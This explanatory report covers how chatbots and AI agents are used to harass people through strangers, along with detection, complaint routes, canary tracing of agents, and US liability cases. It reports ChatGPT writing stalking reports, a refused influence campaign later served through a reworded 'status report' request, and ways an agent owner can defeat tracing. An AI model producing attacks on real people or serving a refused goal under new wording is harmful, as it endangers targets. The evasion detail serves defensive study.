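The company that runs a chatbot usually keeps records of many conversations, which together can reveal a pattern that no single one shows. On Monday, Daniel asks for a friendly notice about a free table. On Wednesday he asks where Maria lives, and on Friday he wants help with a worried letter to her sister. An honest user could make any one of these requests, but anyone who reads all three will notice that he keeps coming back to the same woman and the people around her.

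Repeated focus on one named person is the most obvious pattern to look for across an account's conversations, but it is weak evidence of harassment by itself. A biographer's account would show it, and so would Maria's if she asks a chatbot every night what to do about Daniel. It is stronger evidence when the user keeps asking for text addressed to other people, as Daniel does with the notice and the letter.

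Companies can also link accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that connecting accounts and patterns of behaviour sometimes exposed links between seemingly unrelated activities. Against a lone harasser, this would mainly help a company recognise him when he returns after a ban. James Florence used 62 accounts, so closing them one at a time would hardly have slowed him. But the accounts were spread over nearly 30 platforms, so no single company could have linked them all.

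On a persona service, the best clues may be the messages that strangers send to the persona. If they ask "Maria" whether she is real or which buzzer to press, write that they are on their way, or complain that nobody answered the door, they probably believe they are talking to a real woman. One such message could be role play, but ten from unconnected accounts would be hard to explain that way. No company appears to have published a test of this signal.

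OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the best published example of what an account's history can show. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report. This would normally look like routine office work, but the report described what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI had unusually good evidence in this case, because a lone stalker would have no superiors to write status reports for.

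### Why most automated flags would be wrong

Harassers are rare, so a detector that searched every account would raise mostly false alarms. For example, if a service has a billion accounts and one in a million belongs to someone using it to harass a target through third parties, there are 1,000 harassers. A detector that flags 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would find 900 harassers but also flag about a million innocent users, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

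If each flag took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 80 people. A large company could afford to hire them, but they would have to read the private conversations of a million innocent people to find 900 harassers.

A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent may also be optimistic. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal activity to spot help with cyberattacks. It caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages when set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions. A 5 per cent rate across a billion accounts would mean 50 million false alarms. The comparison is rough, because the paper's figures are for passages and sessions, not accounts, and a cyberattack probably leaves clearer traces than a notice about a table.

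Flags for abusive language would be even less useful, because Daniel has every reason to be polite to the chatbot. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examines people who mistreat the chatbot itself. A moderation system labelled 1.1 per cent of the study's 1.5 million user messages as harassment, but only about a fifth of those also matched a list of abusive and coercive phrases.

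In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), a language model that used the surrounding conversation detected harassment in private messages better than two baseline classifiers did. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for monitoring a whole application over time and keeping logs that investigators can check later. Their warning signs include repeated attempts to get past refusals and automatic publishing without review. Their paper is a position paper on security and does not measure how well such monitoring would catch a stalker.

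### What a complaint adds

The same detector is far more useful if the company applies it to accounts that have drawn credible complaints. Suppose one in five of these complaints is right.

| | All accounts | Accounts named in credible complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Harassers among them | 1,000 | 200 |
| Harassers flagged | 900 | 180 |
| Innocent users flagged | About 1 million | About 1 |
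| Share of flags that are right | About 0.09 per cent | Over 99 per cent |

The detector's accuracy has not changed. It flags 90 per cent of harassers and 0.1 per cent of innocent users, so a flag multiplies the odds that a user is a harasser by 900. That raises odds of one to 999,999 to only about one to 1,111, but odds of one to four to 225 to one.

The result does not depend much on the guess of one in five. If only one complaint in a hundred were right, a flag on the account would still be right about 90 per cent of the time. If we kept the guess of one in five but used rates like those of Alfano and colleagues' detector, the flag would be right about 82 per cent of the time.

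This assumes the two signals are independent, meaning that falsely accused users are no more likely than other innocent users to set off the detector. That assumption could easily be wrong. If Daniel complains about Maria, the company will find that her account is full of questions about him, which a crude detector might flag as obsessive. If the detector wrongly flagged 10 per cent of falsely accused users, it would flag 80 of them alongside the 180 harassers, and only 69 per cent of flags would be right. At 30 per cent, most of the flagged accounts would belong to innocent people.

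When a company receives a notice of abuse, it should therefore have a person promptly examine the account and preserve its records. The reviewer also learns from the notice whose name to look for. By this reasoning, the complaints that Herrick's side sent to Grindr and the notice Doe sent to OpenAI deserved far more attention than an automated flag would have. A company also should not close a case because its detector found nothing. In the example, the detector misses 20 of the 200 harassers, so about one in 40 of the unflagged accounts belongs to a harasser.

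Companies already act on tips from one another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company's investigation of a group in Cambodia began with a lead from WhatsApp. A tip from someone being harassed may be just as good, but that person is less likely to have a contact at OpenAI.

### Harassers complain too

One objection to relying on complaints is that harassers will file their own. Nearly a fifth of the stalkers in the British helpline study had made baseless complaints, and OpenAI's February 2026 report describes the tactic on a much larger scale. The Chinese user claimed that operators had abused Hui Bo, a dissident, on X, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of reports against his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that the operators had sent the reports, but X had restricted Hui Bo's account by late November 2025.

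The user also mentioned fake reports with AI-generated "screenshots", and forged American court papers meant to get content taken off a platform. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes a similar problem at the company, which runs WordPress.com. People continue to exploit the copyright takedown system and increasingly use AI to do so.

These are good reasons not to ban anyone based on a complaint alone, but they don't justify ignoring complaints, because an AI company can check many of them against its own records. Daniel can forge a screenshot of Maria's conversation, but he can't change the company's copy of it. A reviewer who opens her account might find that she was asking how to get a protection order. The false complaint would then have wasted some of the company's time and intruded somewhat on Maria's privacy, though it could do more damage if Daniel had her password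 and had planted messages.

The company can also choose a first response that does little harm if the complaint is false. Hiding a public persona for two days would inconvenience an honest creator very little, and could spare a target dozens of visitors. The company can wait to ban an account until someone has reviewed it. It shouldn't tell the complainant what the reviewer found, or even whether the accused person has an account, because Daniel might complain just to find out.

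Warning the accused person can be dangerous too. OpenAI promises on its complaint form to keep reports confidential, but it also says it will notify the content's owner if it takes action. If Daniel received that notice, he would probably guess who had reported him. Since survivors often fear retaliation, a company should ask the target about timing before it acts, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

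OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* warns that the company may act against people who submit manifestly unfounded notices. Anthropic reserves the right, after a warning, to stop processing notices from people who frequently submit unfounded ones. These policies are fair to users like Maria, as long as reviewers don't mistake persistence for bad faith. A target may have to complain many times about the same man because he keeps opening new accounts.

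### Complaining without an account

A target often has no account with the company whose software is being used to harass her, and she may not know which company it is. Most of the larger services offer her some way to complain, but the forms tend to be for reporting a piece of content, and she may have seen only its effects.

OpenAI's *Report Content* is a public form that asks for web addresses "where available" and an explanation of any illegality. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, people can report a shared conversation without signing in. Under Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, anyone can report content that a user has shared publicly or that the person reporting has received in a Claude output. Google has a special process for people whose likeness appears in an AI-generated image or video.

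Persona services vary more in how they handle reports. JanitorAI's *How To Report Content* lists an email address, a ticket form and a button on each character's page. CHAI's *Urgent Help and Support Services* describes anonymous reporting inside the app. Foundary, which runs a site of AI-generated characters, promises to respond to removal requests within seven business days.

| Company | Route for a target | Main limitation |
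|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public web form | Works best with a link to the content |
| Anthropic | Public web form | Centres on outputs and shared conversations |
| Google (likeness complaints) | Form plus a selfie check | Needs a personal Google account, covers only images and video, and gives no progress updates |
| JanitorAI | Email, ticket form or report button | She has to know about the character |
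| CHAI | Report inside the app | She may have to join the service first |
| Foundary | Removal request | A week is a long time if strangers are visiting |

These routes would suit someone who had found a public character in her name, but they would not help Maria much if Daniel used a private conversation to write the notice, because she can describe the strangers lined up at her door but has no link to send. A better form would ask what reached her, whom she suspects, and which of that person's email addresses or phone numbers she knows. It would also let her attach a police reference and add later incidents to the same case.

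Florence deliberately gave his chatbots his victim's image. Foundary's policy, however, starts from the position that any similarity to a real person is "unintentional and purely coincidental", which may be true of most complaints about a generated face.

There is little evidence about how well any of these routes work. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test in which researchers used an account registered to a 13-year-old to report 20 harmful ChatGPT answers in September 2025. They received one reply in two weeks, and it didn't identify the report it concerned. The test was small, and none of the reports came from a target of harassment, so it shows only that a company can offer a reporting form without answering reports promptly.

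### Checking likenesses, addresses and telephone numbers

Ideally, a service would check consent before anyone could talk to a character based on a real person, but most published safeguards are rules that users must follow. Character.AI's guidelines, in a copy kept by the archive ConductAtlas, forbid users to impersonate private individuals or use someone's name or likeness without permission. JanitorAI's ban on sharing personal details covers people whether or not they use the site. Moderators cannot tell from either rule who "Maria" is.

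Image services have the same problem. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, banned models designed to produce the likenesses of real people. The article says it was unclear how the site would enforce the ban for people who weren't well known, because automated systems could not detect models of them.

Google's selfie check solves part of the problem because it can confirm that the complainant is the person in a picture. A persona service could use a similar check when a user claims that a character is himself. But a face check does nothing about an address in a character's description, and it requires a frightened person to send a company a scan of her face.

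A persona service could block every full address, and telephone numbers too, without having to determine who is real. It could make exceptions for businesses that prove they are at the address, so that a bakery's chatbot could still tell customers where to go. The block would miss a workplace that a persona mentioned only by name, but the service could catch some of these cases by looking across conversations for a persona that keeps directing different strangers to the same place.

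A target's complaint would make the block more precise. If Maria gives the company her address, the company can stop every public persona from repeating it, without deciding who is harassing her or banning anyone. A false request would do little damage, because if Daniel submitted Maria's address, the chatbots would stop giving it out. The company would have to exclude public businesses, or a rival might use the block to hide a restaurant's address. It would also have to guard the list of blocked addresses closely.

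Services can also examine public characters without waiting for complaints or reading private chats. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a research review, describes GPTracker, an automated tool that collected more than 750,000 custom versions of ChatGPT over eight months and talked to many of them. Automated scoring and manual checks identified thousands that broke OpenAI's policies, including some that helped with illegal activities or linked to malicious sites. The project is good evidence that audits can work on this scale, but not that they can recognise when a character imitates a private woman.

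### Tracing an agent to its owner

A company that hosts AI personas can see which account created a character. An AI agent that answers strangers by email is harder to trace, because the recipient can't tell which company's model it uses, and the company can't tell which of its conversations caused the harassment.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose connecting the two with planted markers, which they call canaries. In Maria's case, it could work like this:

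1. Maria reports the messages to an authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The investigator answers the advertisement as Paul did, and includes distinctive markers in the message.
3. The agent passes the message to its model, and the AI company's logs record it.
4. The investigator asks AI companies to search their logs for the markers within a short period around the time of the message.
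5. A company that finds matching accounts can investigate them, suspend them, or identify them to the authorities through the proper legal process.

The simplest marker is a made-up reference code. In the tests, the researchers recovered every code they had put into a conversation. But a code is useless if the agent's owner uses software to alter messages before they reach the model. For those cases, Chocron and colleagues use combinations of ordinary features, such as a mood or a habit of speech. The investigator secretly picks five features from a list of 30, and the company counts a conversation as a match if it detects at least three.

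| What the agent's owner does | Marked conversations found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4 per cent |
| Rewords incoming messages | 83.1 per cent |
| Knows the list of 30 features and rewrites any it finds | 19.2 per cent |

The search also matched 1.5 per cent of unmarked conversations. If 10,000 conversations were active during the period, about 150 innocent ones would match. When the search used nine features and required six to match, the false match rate fell to 0.2 per cent, or about 20 conversations, but the search found only 79 per cent of the marked ones. Chocron and colleagues say that companies should review the matches from either search before they act.

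At that stricter setting, an owner who tried to avoid detection by discarding every suspicious conversation would also have discarded 84 per cent of the unmarked ones. This could deter a harasser, since an agent that ignores most strangers would send far fewer of them to Maria's house.

Chocron and colleagues name harassment of a former partner as one use for tracing, but they tested it only on synthetic twelve-message conversations about everyday topics. The method requires companies that keep logs and are willing to cooperate, and an investigator with the authority to request their help. Maria could not run the search herself. This restriction is probably good, because otherwise Daniel could also use the search to identify people. A match identifies an account but not the person using it.

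### What companies report about harassment

Published misuse reports contain very little about one private person harassing another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, but the report concentrates on authoritarian states, scams, cyberattacks and covert influence. The seven case studies in the February 2026 report cover two scams, four influence operations, and one set of accounts that sought information about Americans.

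The Chinese operation is closest to this report's subject, because the user described harassing people through others. Operators had reportedly spread a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian and posed as American immigration officials to warn another dissident. The user also described how officers might make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the claims, including the obituary, but other claims left no public evidence to check. Much of the content it found did not appear to come from its models.

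One of the scams used a chatbot much as an impersonator might. Paid ads led Indonesian men to an AI "receptionist" that flirted with them and sent them to Telegram, where people and software together pressed them for money. OpenAI banned the accounts behind the scam. The men were the intended victims, unlike the strangers who talked to Florence's chatbots, who were used to reach someone else.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, along with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. It doesn't break the bans down by type of misuse, so we can't tell how many of the banned users were harassers. The low number of reversals doesn't show that nearly all the bans were right, because most banned users never appealed.

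Companies understandably write about organised groups, because governments and journalists are interested in cases such as a Chinese influence operation, while a report on one stalker could identify his victim. The lack of reports on ordinary stalkers is therefore not evidence that they are rare. Without naming anyone, companies could publish the total number of abuse notices they received from non-users, how quickly a person read them, and how often the account's records supported the complaint. That last figure would replace the guess of one in five.

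### The privacy cost

Account-level detection requires a company to keep conversations, connect them and sometimes let staff read them. OpenAI already monitors its services with automated tools and human review. Persona services may hold especially intimate material. The Mozilla Foundation found that CrushOn.ai's privacy policy listed chats and character creation among the sources of users' health information.

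This kind of detection could do targets serious harm. Maria may have told a chatbot where she plans to move and when Daniel is usually at work. She may keep a second account that he doesn't know about, which a system for linking accounts would find. A leak or a careless employee could put her in more danger, and a false alarm could bring the police to her door.

Computing costs no longer limit monitoring much. Alfano and colleagues' detector reduced a model's output by only 0.6 per cent in a test with 64 simultaneous users, although it needed an extra processor. If companies can afford to scan everything, limits on scanning will have to come from law and their own rules.

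Searching a user's conversations after a complaint is much easier to justify than keeping a permanent profile of every user's relationships. The search concerns one suspected person and one target, and the company can record who ran it and why. But the company can only search conversations it still has, so deleting chats quickly limits what it can investigate. As a compromise, it could delete chats on a short schedule but preserve an account's records when it receives a credible notice. This would give other people some privacy, though targets who took months to work out what was happening would lose some evidence.

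### Models on a user's own machine

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it at home. No AI company then has an account to suspend or a log to search, and nobody receives Maria's complaint. Graphika's *Character Flaws* notes that people can adapt open models for character chatbots without oversight from the developer. The Chinese operators used locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and their campaign against Takaichi apparently went ahead without ChatGPT.

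However, many people use open models through hosting companies, which have user accounts and may keep logs. Chocron and colleagues' method covers those services, but not models that run entirely on the owner's own equipment.

Even with a local model, Daniel would need other services to reach third parties, such as a classifieds site for his notice and an email or messaging account for the replies. The companies that run those services can receive complaints and preserve records. His computer may also hold evidence, as Sayer's laptop did, but the police would first have to suspect him and seize it.

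## Can a victim hold the platform or AI company liable?

A harasser may be anonymous, penniless or in prison, so a target who wants compensation may sue the company whose service he used. In the United States, Section 230 may block the lawsuit at the start. If it doesn't, she still has to prove that the company did something wrong and that this caused her harm. Matthew Herrick's suit over the fake Grindr profiles failed mainly because of Section 230, while Doe's suit against OpenAI will probably depend more on proof of wrongdoing and causation.

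### Section 230 and the Herrick ruling

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit applied a three-part test. The law protects a company if:

1. it provides or uses an "interactive computer service"
2. the claim is based on information from another "information content provider"
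3. the claim would treat the company as the publisher or speaker of that information

The first part was easy, because Grindr connects its users through a common server and Herrick's own complaint had called it such a service.

On the second point, Herrick argued that he was suing over how Grindr managed its users, not over anything they wrote. The court disagreed because his claims arose from his ex-boyfriend's profiles and messages. Herrick also argued that Grindr created its own content by automatically locating users. The court rejected this too, because the ex-boyfriend had supplied Herrick's location.

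The product-defect argument failed on the third part. Herrick said the app was defective because it lacked features to prevent impersonation. The judges said these features mattered only because they would have made fake profiles harder to post or easier to remove. The claim therefore still blamed Grindr for not removing someone else's content, and deciding what to remove is part of a publisher's role. The same reasoning defeated his claim that Grindr had responded inadequately to his complaints, so it made no legal difference whether he had sent 50 or 100.

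Some of Herrick's claims also failed for lack of causation. He joined Grindr in 2011 and deactivated his account in 2015, more than a year before the first stranger came. He would have suffered the same harassment whether or not he had read the company's promises or received a warning from it. Many targets are in this position, because a company addresses its promises and warnings to its customers, and a target may not be one.

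The court's argument about design is hard to avoid because nearly every safety feature on a messaging service limits what people can send. A judge could therefore describe nearly any missing feature as a publishing decision. However, the ruling was a summary order, which does not bind courts in later cases.

### Design claims since Herrick

Some courts have since asked whether a company could have made its product safer without policing what users say. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Their sons had died in a high-speed crash, and the parents argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving. Snap could have removed the filter without reading or deleting anyone's messages.

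The same court rejected a design claim in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025). The plaintiff had joined the app at 15, and adults he met through it had assaulted him. The judges held that the duties he proposed would have required Grindr to monitor what its users posted.

A fake profile is more like the second case than the first, because its content harms the target. A rule against reopening banned accounts is arguably closer to a pure design question, since it concerns who may join, but Herrick's similar argument about managing users failed.

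In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled against Meta in a lawsuit brought by the state's attorney general. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) concludes that the ruling "severely limits, or perhaps eliminates" Section 230 in that state. The title is critical of the ruling, so "eliminates" may overstate the effect. If the conclusion is right, a target could have a much better chance in Massachusetts than Herrick had in New York, even though the same federal law applies in both states.

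Section 230 still blocks other suits. A federal judge in California dismissed a claim that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe while allowing cryptocurrency scams, though the plaintiffs may try again, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The law firm Quinn Emanuel thinks plaintiffs are framing their claims differently, but does not see a general retreat from Section 230. Reframing a claim does not always work, since Herrick had already argued that his case was about a defective product and still lost.

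### Who wrote the chatbot's invitation?

Suppose the professor whom James Florence impersonated sued the service that hosted one of his chatbots. Florence had supplied her address, and the chatbot could give it out and add, "Why don't you come over?" The service would presumably meet the first part of the test, because many people access it online. The two sides would dispute the second part, which concerns who created the message.

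Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. A message can therefore have two creators, and a company has no immunity for what it helped to create.

One argument for liability is that the company helped create the invitation. Florence wrote a description, but the model composed the sentences a stranger would have read. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that a chatbot is useful because it produces new text instead of copying what is already online. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that the law does not protect the companies behind chatbots.

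A March 2026 ruling, *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, gives this answer some support. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter explain that the case concerned advertisements, and that Section 230 may not cover those made with a platform's own generative AI. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, that other courts don't have to follow the decision, and that the appeals court may never endorse it.

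The other answer is that the content came from Florence. In Herrick's case, the appeals court said that a service loses its immunity only if it helped to develop "what made the content unlawful", and that tools equally available to good and bad users are neutral assistance. Florence supplied the real woman's name and address, which made his chatbot dangerous. "Why don't you come over?" is harmless when an invented character says it. Crowell & Moring's *The pipe not the posts* argues that Section 230 extends to generative AI, drawing on cases in which courts protected automated recommendations.

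The answer could depend on who wrote the invitation. If Florence wrote it into the description and the chatbot repeated it, the service resembles Craigslist, which displayed the invitations that Sayer had written. If he supplied only the name and address, the model contributed the invitation, one of the three elements that together bring a stranger to the door. The phrase "in whole or in part" seems to cover the second case, so Section 230 should not protect the company there. No court appears to have ruled on a persona chatbot of this kind.

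Legal scholars are also unsure. Eric Goldman, quoted in Reason, suggests the law might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear precedent. Jess Miers, quoted in the same article, finds it hard to justify liability when a company had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. That argument would be a weak defence for a service that advertised having no filter.

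Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 immunity to generative AI, at least when companies seek early dismissal. Women are suing xAI over sexual deepfakes that Grok made of them, and their case may test whether that reluctance extends to claims by people who never used the product. So far, the judge has only declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

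### What Garcia v. Character Technologies decided

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following long conversations with its chatbots. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage. According to Futurism, she wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She dismissed the claims of intentional infliction of emotional distress. The other claims could continue against the company, its two founders and Google, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's side.

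The court did not find that the chatbot was defective or that it caused Sewell's death, and it left open whether a chatbot's output could count as speech after more evidence was heard. The ruling also offers little guidance on Section 230, because Character.AI had not relied on that law, according to the website AI Standard of Care. Garcia, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided these questions.

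Unlike Garcia's son, Florence's victim did not use the product, but that does not necessarily rule out a product liability claim. California has let bystanders sue over defective products since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car crash case. A court would still have to accept that a chatbot is a product and that its maker must guard against the danger of strangers coming to a victim's door.

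### The six claims in Doe v. OpenAI

Doe sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the reports her former boyfriend made with ChatGPT. Her law firm, Edelson PC, makes six claims in the complaint.

| Claim | What Doe says OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Negligent entrustment | Gave ChatGPT back to a man it knew, or should have known, would misuse it |
| Negligence | Designed GPT-4o carelessly, restored his account and failed to investigate her notice |
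| Product liability: design defect | Supplied a product less safe than consumers expect, with risks greater than its benefits |
| Product liability: failure to warn | Gave no adequate warning that ChatGPT could reinforce delusions and produce convincing attacks on real people |
| Negligence: failure to warn | Failed to give the warnings a careful company would have given, even after it learned about this user |
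| Unfair competition | Misled the public about safety and, through ChatGPT, practised psychology without a licence |

Under the rule of negligent entrustment, a car's owner can be liable for lending it to a drunk friend. The rule fits the allegation that OpenAI banned the man and restored his account a day later. But courts developed it for physical things such as cars and guns, and may hesitate to apply it to an online account.

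Besides money, Doe wants the court to order changes to ChatGPT, including quick review of stalking reports and independent audits. She also wants OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from producing clinical-style analyses of identifiable people, which would have prevented the ones about her. If OpenAI applied such an order broadly, though, ChatGPT might also refuse to tell Maria whether Daniel's behaviour fits a dangerous pattern.

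None of the six claims is for defamation, though that might seem the obvious claim to bring over false reports. A Georgia court had ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case in May 2025. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person could have taken the output as fact. That reasoning would apply poorly to Doe's case, because her relatives and managers received finished reports and may never have seen the warnings.

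### The order on the user's account

On 13 April 2026, four days after Doe sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, Bloomberg Government reported. OpenAI had already suspended the account, on 8 April according to the company and on 9 April according to Doe's lawyers. The order therefore mainly stopped OpenAI from reversing its decision, as it had in August.

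The order is not a finding that OpenAI was negligent. In California, a judge considering an emergency order weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong case on one can make up for a weak case on the other. Doe said her life was in danger, while suspending one account would do OpenAI almost no harm. She had also asked that OpenAI tell her if the man tried to return, and that it warn the police and anyone else he might have threatened. Press reports of the order mention neither request.

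The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) objects that the man was not a party to the case, so he had no chance to defend his right to use ChatGPT. At the hearing, OpenAI cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. The blog's founder, law professor Eugene Volokh, sees no constitutional problem if OpenAI bans the man voluntarily, but thinks a court order to do so raises serious ones. Volokh allows that an emergency order might be justified when another court has found that someone committed a crime and is seriously unwell.

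The man lost access to one chatbot for about three weeks, a much smaller restriction than the one in *Packingham*. But Volokh asks whether a judge could cut off someone's Gmail account in the same way, which would be far more serious. Notifying the user and giving him a prompt chance to respond would answer much of the objection, as long as the notice did not put Doe in more danger.

The outcome of the 6 May hearing does not appear to be public. On 27 May, Edelson PC (2026) still described only the allegations in the case. Twelve other ChatGPT cases are proceeding together in the same San Francisco court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The court ordered this before Doe sued, and it is unclear whether her case has joined them.

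### Did OpenAI owe her a duty?

People generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime, but this changes if they helped create the danger. In its request for the emergency order, Edelson PC relies on a 2001 California ruling that people must not expose others to unreasonable risk through a third person's "reasonably foreseeable conduct".

Doe therefore has to show that OpenAI increased the danger rather than merely failing to stop it. Her best facts are that ChatGPT wrote the reports and that OpenAI restored the man's account. OpenAI could reply that it only restored his access to a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use harmlessly.

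Some relationships also create a duty to protect outsiders. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. Doe's claim that ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed psychologist brings this case to mind, but a therapist has professional training and a limited number of patients, and OpenAI cannot know each user as a therapist knows a patient. This difference matters less once an employee has reviewed an account, or a named woman has written to say that its owner is stalking her.

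In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff says that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI responded that it had no way of knowing his plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A widow suing over the shooting has argued that the First Amendment does not shield the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

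A win for OpenAI in Florida would not necessarily defeat Doe's case. OpenAI argues there that it didn't know about the danger, whereas Doe had told the company who the man was, what he was doing and to whom. She already knew about the danger, so she needed OpenAI to examine the account rather than warn her.

### Was the harm foreseeable?

Doe's lawyers say that OpenAI received three signals before the worst threats: the "Mass Casualty Weapons" flag, the man's frantic emails and her notice. The flag may be the weakest of these, though it is the most dramatic. The man's account also contained a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation". Volokh thinks the title more likely referred to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses than to a plan to kill. The complaint lists a file about "400 Million In-Utero Asphyxiations Per Night", which supports Volokh's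 reading.

The same theory may have set off the weapons flag, since an automated filter could mistake text about millions of suffocations for a planned attack. This is only a guess, but it would explain why an employee reversed the ban. Strange titles in an account are also easier to read as warnings after an arrest. Doe's notice was a much clearer warning, since she identified the man as her stalker and explained how he was using the reports.

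A company can foresee one kind of harm without foreseeing another, so evidence that OpenAI knew its chatbot could endanger a suicidal user would not be enough to show that it foresaw danger to the user's mother or former girlfriend. A related lawsuit concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the case while a state case went ahead, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Courthouse News reports that he doubted the state case would settle whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to other people in a way that caused Adams's death.

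### Can the company cause harm that someone else chose to do?

The man chose to send the reports and make the threats. A deliberate crime can break the chain of causation from someone else's carelessness, but usually not if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock can't escape liability just because a burglar came in. Innocent agency doesn't help Doe here, because it attributes an instrument's act to the harasser, not the harasser's act to the instrument.

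California asks whether the company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The answer may differ for each part of the campaign.

| Alleged harm | ChatGPT's part | What OpenAI knew about Doe |
|---|---|---|
| Reports sent before late August 2025 | Wrote them | Nothing, unless staff had read the chats |
| Reports sent from September to mid-November | Wrote them | It had a link to a report with her full name |
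| Voicemails and a text, November to January | None directly | It had her notice |
| Encoded message, 31 December | Encoded a sentence | It had her notice |

Doe's evidence of causation is strongest for the reports, but the best evidence that OpenAI knew about her dates from after many of them had been sent. The campaign had lasted seven months when she notified OpenAI. The man then left voicemails in his own voice, and free software could have encoded his sentence just as easily. Doe alleges that he was free to produce more reports after her notice, but the later events dated in her legal complaint are threats.

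Her lawyers address this gap by arguing that ChatGPT fed his delusions throughout and that the restored account emboldened him. That may be true, but they would have to show that he would have behaved differently without ChatGPT, which his illness makes hard to prove. The chat logs could help either side, depending on whether his threats tended to follow what the chatbot had told him.

### Knowledge and the notice of abuse

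Doe does not accuse OpenAI of aiding the harassment, perhaps because that claim would require more knowledge than negligence does. A company can be negligent because of what it should have known, but it is generally liable for aiding a wrong only if it knew about the wrong and assisted anyway. Without that rule, Paul and the delivery firms that eBay's security team used would count as aiding harassment they knew nothing about.

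The Supreme Court applied the rule to online services in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the Islamic State use their platforms. The court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had not consciously taken part in the attack, even though they knew in general that terrorists had accounts.

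The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims do make an aiding claim. According to Edelson PC, which also represents them, OpenAI's safety team reviewed the killer's account, concluded that the threat was credible and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders allegedly overruled the team. Proving this would show that OpenAI knew far more about one user than the companies in *Taamneh* did. But the families would still have to show that OpenAI knowingly assisted the attack, and closing the account and staying silent is not obviously assistance.

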